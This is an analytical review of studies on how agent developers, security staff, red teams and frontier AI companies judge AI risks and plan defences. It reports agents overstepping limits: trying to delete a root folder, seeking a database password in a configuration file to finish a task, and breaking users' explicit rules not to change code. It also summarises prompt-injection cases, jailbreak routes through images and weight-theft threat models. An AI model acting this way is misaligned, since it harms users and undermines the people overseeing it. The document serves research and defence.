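The 35 developers worked on different products, most often for customer support, IT or internal company services. All of them had already dealt with risks in an agent, so they were probably more aware of such risks than most developers. None of them had "security" in their job title.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about one product. The developer chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, such as "fairness" or "reliability and safety". The researchers had matched each principle with risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that combines several existing lists of AI risks. The developer rated how relevant those risks were to the product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance during the interview.

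Lee and colleagues list the five risks for every participant, apparently in ranked order. The table counts the most notable ones.

| Risk | Developers who had it to rank | Ranked it first | Ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information to users or to other software | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Attacks on the agent or on the tools and data it relies on | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 15 | 3 | 0 |
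| Incomplete testing of the agent | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Unnecessary or repeated actions | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of fixing the agent and keeping it up to date | 10 | 1 | 6 |

If the developers had ranked their risks at random, about five would have put leaks first and about five would have put attacks first. Thirteen put leaks first, far more than five, so leaks were a real priority. Three put attacks first, which is only slightly fewer than five, so the rankings don't show that developers considered attacks less important than other risks.

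The questionnaire also limited who could rank an attack. All 16 people with an attack on their list had chosen "reliability and safety". Another 12 had chosen "privacy protection and security" but not "reliability and safety", and none of them had an attack to rank. This suggests that the questionnaire offered attacks only under "reliability and safety". Developers who were worried about attackers, and chose "privacy protection and security" for that reason, may therefore have been unable to rank an attack.

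One of the attacks, "exploit trust mismatch", had a confusing name. The atlas defines it as using injected input to get past a trust boundary, but when Lee and colleagues describe a developer who ranked it last, they treat it as exploiting users' trust in the agent. Developers who read it that way would have been ranking a different risk from the one the atlas defines.

### The developers' reasons and defences

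When Lee and colleagues asked for reasons, 14 developers said they had considered whether a risk would stop the agent from doing its job well. Thirteen considered whether users would trust the agent and find it usable, and 12 considered how severe failures would be once it was in service. Eleven considered the legal consequences, and nine considered the concerns of clients or the business. One developer prioritised leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients always worried about them. Another was less concerned about agents calling the wrong tool because larger models had stopped making that mistake.

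The researchers conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. The rankings are weak evidence for this. Only three of the 35 developers had chosen the principle that covers jobs and the environment, so hardly anyone ranked those harms. The risk of leaks covers both personal information and trade secrets, and most of the people who ranked it put it first. They may have cared more about losing a client than about the person whose data leaked, but the ranking doesn't distinguish between these concerns.

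To study defences, the interviewers asked each developer to draw a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and consequences on the right. The developer then adds whatever the team has done to prevent each cause or limit each consequence.

Many of these measures made the agent less independent. Fifteen developers restricted it to set steps or responses, and one had replaced a flexible agent with a fixed workflow. Eight limited its tools, and seven required a person to approve or revise its actions. Other measures came from ordinary security. Eleven developers filtered the agent's inputs or outputs, and nine controlled which data and tools it could use. For example, one agent could read a confidential sales database and search Google, but could not combine the two, because a search could send confidential data to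 Google.

Seventeen developers worried that their defences were inconsistent, often because these relied on language models too. One said that using a second model to check the first added "another point of failure". Another found that the rules he or she had written into an agent's instructions were "not really constraints", since the agent could break them. Ordinary software outside the model enforces permissions more dependably, whether the agent is making a mistake or following an attacker's instructions.

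IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide tools for AI governance at the time. Lee and colleagues mention them but did not assess how well they covered the risks of agents, so the study can't show whether they influenced anyone's answers. Nine developers said agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one described having "zero resources available". This suggests the board and tools had not given everyone usable guidance.

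### What the security operations staff rated

Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack systems, with permission, to find weaknesses), four chief information security officers and two managers of security operations centres. They came from 17 organisations, and most worked in Western Europe. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the first and last participants may have had quite different AI models in mind.

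Participants first suggested ways to use language models in their work and placed each one on a grid by impact and feasibility. They rated writing incident reports high on both. They rated detecting attacks in network logs low on feasibility, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question, which one red teamer considered unacceptable when generating alarms.

Each participant then drew and criticised an ideal workflow that used a language model. The interviewers waited until after this exercise to present five risks, which participants rated for impact and likelihood on a three-point scale.

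| Risk | What it means | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Staff depend on the model and stop checking its answers | The highest-rated risk in almost every interview |
| Hallucination | The model states something false | A majority considered the impact critical |
| Data leakage | The model or its provider exposes sensitive information | High impact, but almost all thought that running the model on their own machines would solve it |
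| Bias | The model treats some cases unfairly or gives them the wrong priority | Ratings differed sharply, and many dismissed it |
| Model drift | The model becomes less accurate as conditions change | Generally manageable |

Participants feared over-reliance mainly because it could lead them to miss an attack. Analysts in these centres have traditionally struggled with false alarms, which waste time but can be dismissed after a check. If a model labels a real intrusion as harmless and nobody checks, the attacker stays in the network. One chief information security officer described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

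### The attacks they named, and differences between roles

Thurner and colleagues left attack techniques such as prompt injection and poisoning off their list because they wanted to ask about the consequences of using language models. Many participants raised such attacks anyway. These unprompted mentions are better evidence of concern than high ratings for listed attacks would be, although the researchers don't report exactly how many participants made them.

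An analyst warned that prompt injection could let someone take over a language model completely and that no reliable defence existed. A red teamer had found a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that revealed the salaries of everyone at the company. Another expected attackers to concentrate on language models because so much data now passes through them.

One engineer thought the danger was high for public models and lower for private ones. That makes sense for attacks that require querying the model, but less so for prompt injection, which can reach a private model through the text it reads. One participant's team, for example, had built a tool to examine more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filter. A red teamer made a similar point about models that run on a company's own machines, and wanted "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks" (written procedures for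 handling them).

Participants in different roles emphasised different problems:

- Red teamers were especially worried about AI tools with powerful permissions.
- Engineers worried about one customer's data leaking to another.
- Managers and security chiefs worried about who controlled the models and about careless staff. One reported that employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.
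- Managers valued automation, while analysts stressed the need to check results by hand.

These differences make sense, since a red teamer looks for permissions to abuse and a manager is responsible for the staff. But they are only hints, because Thurner and colleagues did not design the study to compare roles, it included only three red teamers, and people in the same role often disagreed. One analyst thought that letting a model respond to incidents automatically was too risky, while another thought that a slow response was worse, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day.

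### Attackers and malfunctions

Respondents in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues sometimes treated accidents as attacks, and agents make the two harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues report that ten IBM developers were concerned about "attacks" on the resources an agent uses, a category that includes harm the agent could cause by itself. In one developer's example, the company's cybersecurity team flagged an agent that was trying to delete the root folder, which contains all of a computer's files. There is no sign that an attacker was involved. The same developer had also found in testing that a malicious outsider could take control of the agent and the system it ran on.

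The security staff mostly described a situation in which the model makes an ordinary mistake, such as overlooking an unfamiliar type of malware, and an attacker benefits without having interfered with the model. This fits neither category neatly. A security specialist can therefore rate hallucination as critical because attackers could benefit from it, while a developer of a customer support agent gives it the same rating because customers will get wrong answers.

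An agent can also break security rules without anyone telling it to. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. One said that an agent that can't finish a task by normal means might look for the database password in a configuration file and use it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents involving agents, adopts an international standard's definition of an attack, which includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access. That definition doesn't specify who makes the attempt, so the agent's search for a password could count as an attack even though no person intended harm.

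Only one of the 28 developers had a background in security or privacy. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly about security and privacy risks, the developers often described malfunctions, such as false statements or content unsuitable for children. Only one mentioned prompt injection without being asked about it, and 11 did not know about risks such as evasion even when the interviewers mentioned them. One developer had seen a viewer type "developer mode" and tell an AI presenter to meow like a cat 100 times, which it started to do. This prompt injection was harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to give a more damaging instruction to an agent with access to customer records.

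Many of the security staff raised such attacks when asked about something else, and their contrast with the independent developers is the best hint in these studies that a security background matters. But the independent developers also lacked a company's colleagues, money and formal procedures, so their background may not be the only reason for the difference.

Records of real incidents suggest that developers have good reason to worry about malfunctions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. Of the 72 that did harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Some agents broke an explicit rule from their user, such as an order not to change any code. For 2025 the catalogue lists 50 incidents with an attacker and 13 without one. For January to October 2026 it lists 59 and 77, so nearly all the growth came from incidents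 without an attacker.

Attacks account for 109 of the 199 incidents in the same catalogue, more than half, if they are counted before they do any harm. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them on products already on the market, ten were attack campaigns, and ten were harmful incidents with an attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found a similar pattern in a separate collection. Actual harm was concentrated in real-world incidents and safety failures, whereas research attacks were nearly all demonstrations. They warn that such figures reflect which events people record, not how risky agents are in use.

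Some attacks may also be missing from the records, because a prompt injection that copies a company's files may leave no obvious sign, while an agent that deletes them causes noticeable damage. The low number of known attacks is a good reason for developers to deal with malfunctions first, but it doesn't justify leaving attackers out of the threat model.

Attackers can also make a rare failure common. Suppose an email agent reads 100 messages a day and obeys a harmful instruction in one message out of 10,000. If those failures were random, one would happen about every 100 days. But an attacker who discovers which wording works can send it every day. Testing the agent on ordinary emails would measure how often it fails at random, but would be little help in estimating how often an attacker could make it fail.

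### Who should catch the mistake

The two groups had very different expectations of the people who use AI. Some IBM developers relied on users to approve an agent's actions, which is also common elsewhere. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. The security staff doubted that people would keep checking. One manager described how staff find that a model works well, skip a review because skipping is easier, and keep doing so until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

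Over-reliance was the security staff's most serious concern, but only two IBM developers listed over- or under-reliance, and both ranked it last. Two people are too few to represent developers. Still, some of the security staff were describing how a safeguard fails, and a developer who had never seen it fail could easily overlook the problem.

Neither group had a settled view of who was responsible. Fifteen of the 35 developers told Lee and colleagues that they had limited control over some risks, usually because another team had built the component or they considered the problem someone else's job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulation to the organisation. Another called the agent a tool and said that if it worked badly, "the office worker is to blame". A third argued that no employee should lose their job over an agent's mistake.

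Many of the security staff blamed their own organisations more than the model. About half of them told Thurner and colleagues that hallucinations came from a lack of context, such as details of a customer's systems. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information showing they were routine. The participants attributed over-reliance mostly to human factors such as fatigue, time pressure and lack of expertise. The researchers point out that the participants were experts in security, not language models, and may have misjudged the causes. One engineer who used language models every day admitted not fully understanding them.

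Accountability to customers was a separate worry. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the supplier would be responsible if a model's mistake let in ransomware, and doubted that a customer would accept the technology as an excuse.

Smaller developers also passed on responsibility. Ten of the 28 people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues assigned some of it to others, such as the platforms they used or the users themselves. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the language model, which they give vague instructions, or to users who can't fully judge the risk. A survey described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* suggests that organisations also differ on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, with 28% naming security or IT, 25% development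 or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% are unsure.

### Why the two studies don't test expertise

The interviewers asked the developers and the security staff different questions. Each IBM developer ranked five risks drawn from their own questionnaire, so the lists varied between developers. Every security participant rated the same five risks, none of which was an attack technique. A developer's top ranking and a security specialist's "high" rating therefore can't be compared directly. The developers had also seen the atlas's list of risks before their interviews, which makes their comments about attacks less spontaneous than those of the security staff.

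The systems the two groups discussed differed just as much. The developers discussed agents they had built for other people, such as one that handled bank transactions. The security staff mostly discussed using general-purpose models in their own work, though some had helped build tools for their teams. Anyone who uses a model to look for intruders, whether or not they have security training, has reason to fear missing one. The developers who ranked an agent's unnecessary actions first may have done so because users would complain about a slow product, and a security specialist responsible for that product might have ranked them first too.

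All the developers worked for one large technology company, while the security staff came from organisations ranging from fewer than 50 employees to more than 10,000. Thurner and colleagues recruited people with experience of language models, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to volunteer. The difference between the two groups could come from their employers, their products or the way the researchers found them.

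No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked both agent developers and security operations staff about the same AI agents. Aikido's *2026 State of AI in Security & Development* comes closest, with a survey of 450 developers, security leaders and application security engineers in Europe and the United States. But it mainly covers code written by AI, and Aikido sells security software, so the company benefits if readers are worried.

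The two studies include only one case where people from both professions clearly dealt with the same agent, an IBM agent that tried to delete the root folder. The security team noticed the problem, which was apparently a malfunction. Security staff can catch a dangerous action without suspecting an attacker, and a comparison that counted only the attacks each group named would leave this out.

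## How generative AI red teams decide what to test

Red teams, which try to make a system fail so its owner can fix it, take their name from US military exercises during the Cold War. Ray explains in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* that the red team played the Soviet side and the blue team played the United States and its allies. Security specialists later borrowed the term for simulated break-ins, which the blue team defended against. AI companies now also use it for testing models that generate text, images and other content.

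No red team can test everything, so readers can infer a lot about a team's threat model from the tests it runs. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" A team that tries to make a chatbot insult customers has answered this differently from one that tries to reach the customers' records. But a team may also skip a danger because another team covers it or the client won't pay for the test, and someone outside the team may have chosen the tests.

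### Keyword lists, clients and deadlines

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Five were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who also did red teaming, and two worked for outside firms that clients hire. Five were university researchers, one was a product manager, and one was an outside expert in risk management. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

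In companies, someone else often supplied the list of risks. One participant worked at a social media platform whose AI wrote comments under users' posts. The four team members divided up a list of keywords to watch for, and their meetings covered only those words. The risk expert, who tested a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The expert's team then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such testing can find only the risks that the people who wrote the list had already thought of. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would pass if its answer contained none of the listed words.

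Other participants decided what to test based on guidance from clients or the model's developers. One firm recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. University researchers had more freedom to choose their own questions.

Timing also limited what red teams could test. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a basic design flaw is expensive and delays the product. In one test of weather software, the red team broke into the system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no means of fixing the flaw. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. That participant also described a project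 where six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. These are the study's clearest accounts of pressure, but they all come from the two participants at outside firms, so in-house teams may face less of it.

Some managers discouraged tests of familiar attacks. One told the red team to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That assumption is risky, and checking it is a good reason to have a red team. Another problem, according to one researcher, was that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws in the training and became less creative.

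An engineer at an online retailer described a company that aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender. A red team at a company with that goal has little reason to look for harms that regulators don't check.

Participants in Ren and colleagues' study most often lacked knowledge about users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers, shoppers, or people who easily believe what they read. Few had drawn on research with users. One exception was a survey which found that older people were unlikely to trust the technology again after a single false alert.

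Experts could not always predict how a generative AI product would cause harm. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who understood the possible harm but didn't know how generative AI worked. Users found standard psychological questionnaires confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot sent them. Security specialists who have never studied attacks on models have a similar gap in their knowledge.

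The study is better evidence about organisations than about expertise. Its table of participants gives their roles and employers but not whether they had any security training. Some findings may be specific to China, particularly those about the government's lists of sensitive terms.

### Harms that come with a dataset

Many red teamers test language models with datasets of prompts or conversations designed to provoke harmful answers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who worked with such datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted.

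Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search. The number of possible prompts is practically endless, so they tried to find as many different prompts that made the model fail as they could. They judged their work mainly by the share of attempts that succeeded and by how varied the attempts were. The other two saw it as classification, in which researchers decide in advance what counts as offensive or contradictory and then measure how accurately they can detect it.

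Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to training. They link the search approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the classification approach to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The participants' descriptions of their expertise fit this explanation only loosely. Five listed natural language processing, but three of them took the search approach. Only two people listed reinforcement learning. Background may have influenced the choice, but so may published research on red teaming, most of which treats it as a search.

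Red teamers who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of failure. They reused datasets because few existed when some of them started, and because using the same one as earlier researchers made results easier to compare. One participant used BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories, and found that many of its entries described the same harmful action in different words. A model could therefore pass many tests that covered relatively few dangers. Others filtered their data with automatic classifiers, and so adopted the definitions of harm used by the people who built them.

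Participants made personal judgements too:

- One tested mostly requests for help with illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious.
- One removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset after disagreeing with how its creators had labelled them.
- One, whose team was building a dataset about social stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.
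- One set 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another read real conversations first and then sorted them into six.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, in which a user sends one message and the model answers it. Combined with a ready-made list of harmful questions, this amounts to an unwritten threat model in which the attacker is a user who gets one message and the damage is a bad answer. It leaves out a user who conceals a harmful purpose over a long conversation, and an outsider who plants a prompt injection in a document. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most AI experts also fail to consider insiders.

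None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science. This affects how teams judge results as well as which tests they choose. A model may answer a dangerous request with invented instructions, and a computer scientist may be unable to tell them from instructions that would work. One participant said that judging answers about toxic chemicals required a professional. Without that expertise, a team could spend its time on harmless failures and underestimate a serious one.

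### Microsoft's mixed team

Microsoft's AI Red Team has both kinds of specialist. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who also led the company's 2020 interview study, founded it in 2018 with cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading research at Microsoft into whether generative AI could harm people, including when nobody intended it to. According to Ray, the two groups combined and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

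In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar says that the team's existing tools, procedures and list of failures no longer worked when it received early access to GPT-4 in 2022. Its experienced security specialists also had to revise their threat model. Skilled hackers and hostile governments were still a threat, but so were rude children and malicious adults with little technical ability.

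Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team had completed more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, by October 2024. The team starts with the harm a product could cause and works backwards to how someone could cause it. The potential harm depends partly on what the model can do and partly on where people use it. The same model is more dangerous summarising patients' records than helping someone write fiction. For each test, the team records whom it is imitating, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.

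In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content. The paper describes five cases.

| System | Whom the team imitated | What the team tested or found |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Malicious user | It usually refused harmful requests in text but often accepted them through an image |
| Language model | Scammer | Combined with speech software, it could hold an automated scam conversation |
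| Chatbot | User in distress | The team tested whether its replies could harm the user's mental health; the paper gives no result |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | The team tested for gender stereotypes in pictures of people at work; the paper gives no figures |
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | An outdated component could give an attacker access to internal resources |

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say which specialists found which failures, so the cases can't show what each profession contributed. Security engineers routinely look for the kind of flaw found in the video application, and the product team fixed it in the usual way, by updating and isolating the component. For the chatbot, the red team has been developing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The image test required no knowledge of how to break into systems. The team wrote prompts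 that didn't mention gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

In several operations, the team also asked subject experts to judge answers that neither its own members nor a language model could evaluate reliably. The paper lists medicine, cybersecurity and weapons as fields where this expertise is necessary. The computer scientists whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had no help from such experts.

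The best argument for a mixed team is an operation that combined several weaknesses. The testers manipulated a model into revealing details of the surrounding software, then used it to write code that extracted users' private data. A tester who examined only the model's answers might have stopped after the first step, and one who examined only the software might not have realised that the model could be used to attack it.

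Microsoft chose the five cases as examples, so they don't show how common each failure is. Four of them concern harmful content or misuse, yet Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that traditional security exploits "still rule". Microsoft also hasn't published a comparison of its mixed team with separate teams working on the same product.

Even a record of who found what would be hard to interpret, because companies choose specialists to match the risks they already have in mind. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal staff at OpenAI generally set the first priorities for testing. For GPT-4 these included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 the company put more weight on misinformation and bias. A chemist's discovery of a chemical risk therefore partly reflects the decision to invite a chemist. Outside testers can still add to these priorities, and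 red teaming can uncover problems that are new to the company. In tests of GPT-4o's speech, for example, the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

### Security testing and content testing

The term "red teaming" covers at least two jobs, so differences between teams may come from their assignments rather than their expertise. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a report on a workshop with people from government, universities and companies, red teamers in cybersecurity usually try to gain unauthorised access to a system, while those in AI often try to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. A content tester who never mentions stolen passwords may know about them but have a different task.

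Both interview studies selected people who mostly tested content, which seriously limits their use as evidence about expertise. Ren and colleagues excluded people whose red teaming didn't concern harm to users, including two who tested AI for textile factories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded work centred on security exploits or code generation. Neither study could therefore show whether security specialists would have chosen different tests.

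Published research is divided in much the same way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system for ordinary weaknesses or exploiting them. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. This contrast is partly a result of how papers are classified, since a paper about attacking a model is likely to count as AI red teaming. Papers also give an incomplete picture of practice, as Microsoft's team does both kinds of work.

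The two jobs overlap in practice. The outside testers in China described their work as imitating hackers, but they also fed false information to models and made the weather software generate fake disaster reports, as a content tester might.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both the members of a red team and their instructions can change which risks it covers. To isolate the effect of the members' backgrounds, a researcher would have to keep the instructions the same. If a pharmacy asks a security engineer to break into its chatbot's database and a pharmacist to look for unsafe advice, their reports will differ because their tasks do, whatever their training. If the pharmacy instead asked both to find the most serious ways the chatbot could fail, a consistent difference across many pairs of engineers and pharmacists would be evidence that background matters.

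Different jobs can't explain every difference, however, because the people who built or reused datasets did similar work but still disagreed about which harms to include. Dividing up the work also means deciding which threats to test for. If a company orders only content tests, nobody may examine the software around the model, even if every tester does an excellent job.

Sinha and colleagues want to combine AI and cybersecurity red teams because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether or not it involves AI. Opponents reply that AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. The case for combining the teams is strongest when there is an attacker. Knowing how criminals behave is little help in testing how a chatbot responds to a distressed user who isn't trying to defeat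 the system. Sinha and colleagues accept that security teams should consult psychologists, sociologists or other experts about such harms. They also recommend that a red team and its client agree on an explicit threat model before testing starts, so that readers of the results can tell whether the team deliberately excluded a danger or never considered it.

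## Which attackers frontier AI developers plan for

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have to decide which attackers they will try to stop from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic publishes its decisions and logs each change. In 2025 it excluded more insiders from the attackers it plans to stop, arguing that they added little risk. In 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to protect against theft by states, mainly because its competitors might not make the same commitment.

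Model weights are an attractive target because a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The US research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief needs little more than computing power. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND estimated that generating about 750 words with such a model costs less than half a cent.

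### RAND's scale of attackers and security

RAND sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, uses the same definitions.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
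| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
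| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

Each attacker level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. Unlike general maturity models, which rate how an organisation works, these levels depend on which attackers the system can keep out. RAND defines the top level more cautiously, as security that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most OC5 operations, and wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve it.

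RAND also lists the minimum measures for each level. SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, such as encrypting the weights and logging who uses them. It does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model.

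### How RAND drew up the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

With the experts' help, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. For each attacker level, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each method was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and ordinary insiders could leave them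 out.

Each rating applies to a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. If attackers made 20 independent attempts to steal the weights, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This matters most for states, because RAND estimates that the most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

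The scale is most reliable at SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also agreed more about hacking than about bribery, physical break-ins and compromised suppliers.

RAND does not report whether security staff and AI staff gave different ratings, but it notes that even some senior security experts had never heard of certain tools that well-resourced states use, or assumed the tools couldn't work. General security knowledge may therefore not be enough to judge what the strongest attackers can do. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

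Which attackers matter also depends on what a company is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. An employee can give away an insight in a short conversation, which is impossible with terabytes of weights. The 20 experts in that study were most worried about attackers who recruit, manipulate or talk to staff. They rated some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for OC1 attackers. Both RAND reports set out what a company would probably need once it has chosen which attackers to plan for, but neither recommends which to choose.

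### Anthropic's choice in May 2025

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from AI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's framework is a useful example because it names the attackers that the company leaves out of its planning.

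Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 14 May 2025. It set a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

| Type of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
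| Outside groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| States | Broad attacks that do not single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees | "Basic" insider risk | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised |

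This scope is close to OC1 to OC3 on RAND's scale, except in how it treats insiders. RAND's OC3 includes anyone inside the organisation with significant access, such as a senior researcher, whereas Anthropic decided which insiders to include by how sophisticated they were.

The wider exclusion of insiders was new in this version. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's experts had generally agreed a year earlier that insiders were a significant source of risk. The two positions are compatible because the experts were judging how thieves might get the weights, while Anthropic was judging how much harm would follow.

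Anthropic justified all these exclusions by the level of danger, as it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make the excluded states and groups much more able to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps amateurs.

On insider theft, Anthropic argued that the weapons scenarios required many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. For models that automate research, it considered the main danger to be sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

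The argument about weapons is incomplete because a state or an employee with no interest in making a weapon could still sell the weights or post them online, where amateurs could get them. A developer can fix a jailbreak but can't recall copied weights. RAND notes that a leading model had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and possibly twice, by 2024.

Even if few employees could steal the weights, the risk of theft also depends on how likely each one is to do so. If 50 employees could steal them and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 5% a year. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely, but it gave no estimate of either risk when it explained the change.

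### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 2.2 also required, at minimum, protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

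The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The table summarises the security parts of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
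|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Take precautions against opportunistic theft, so that individuals and small teams do not become much more dangerous |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the AI | Stop even well-resourced groups, probably with security close to SL4 |
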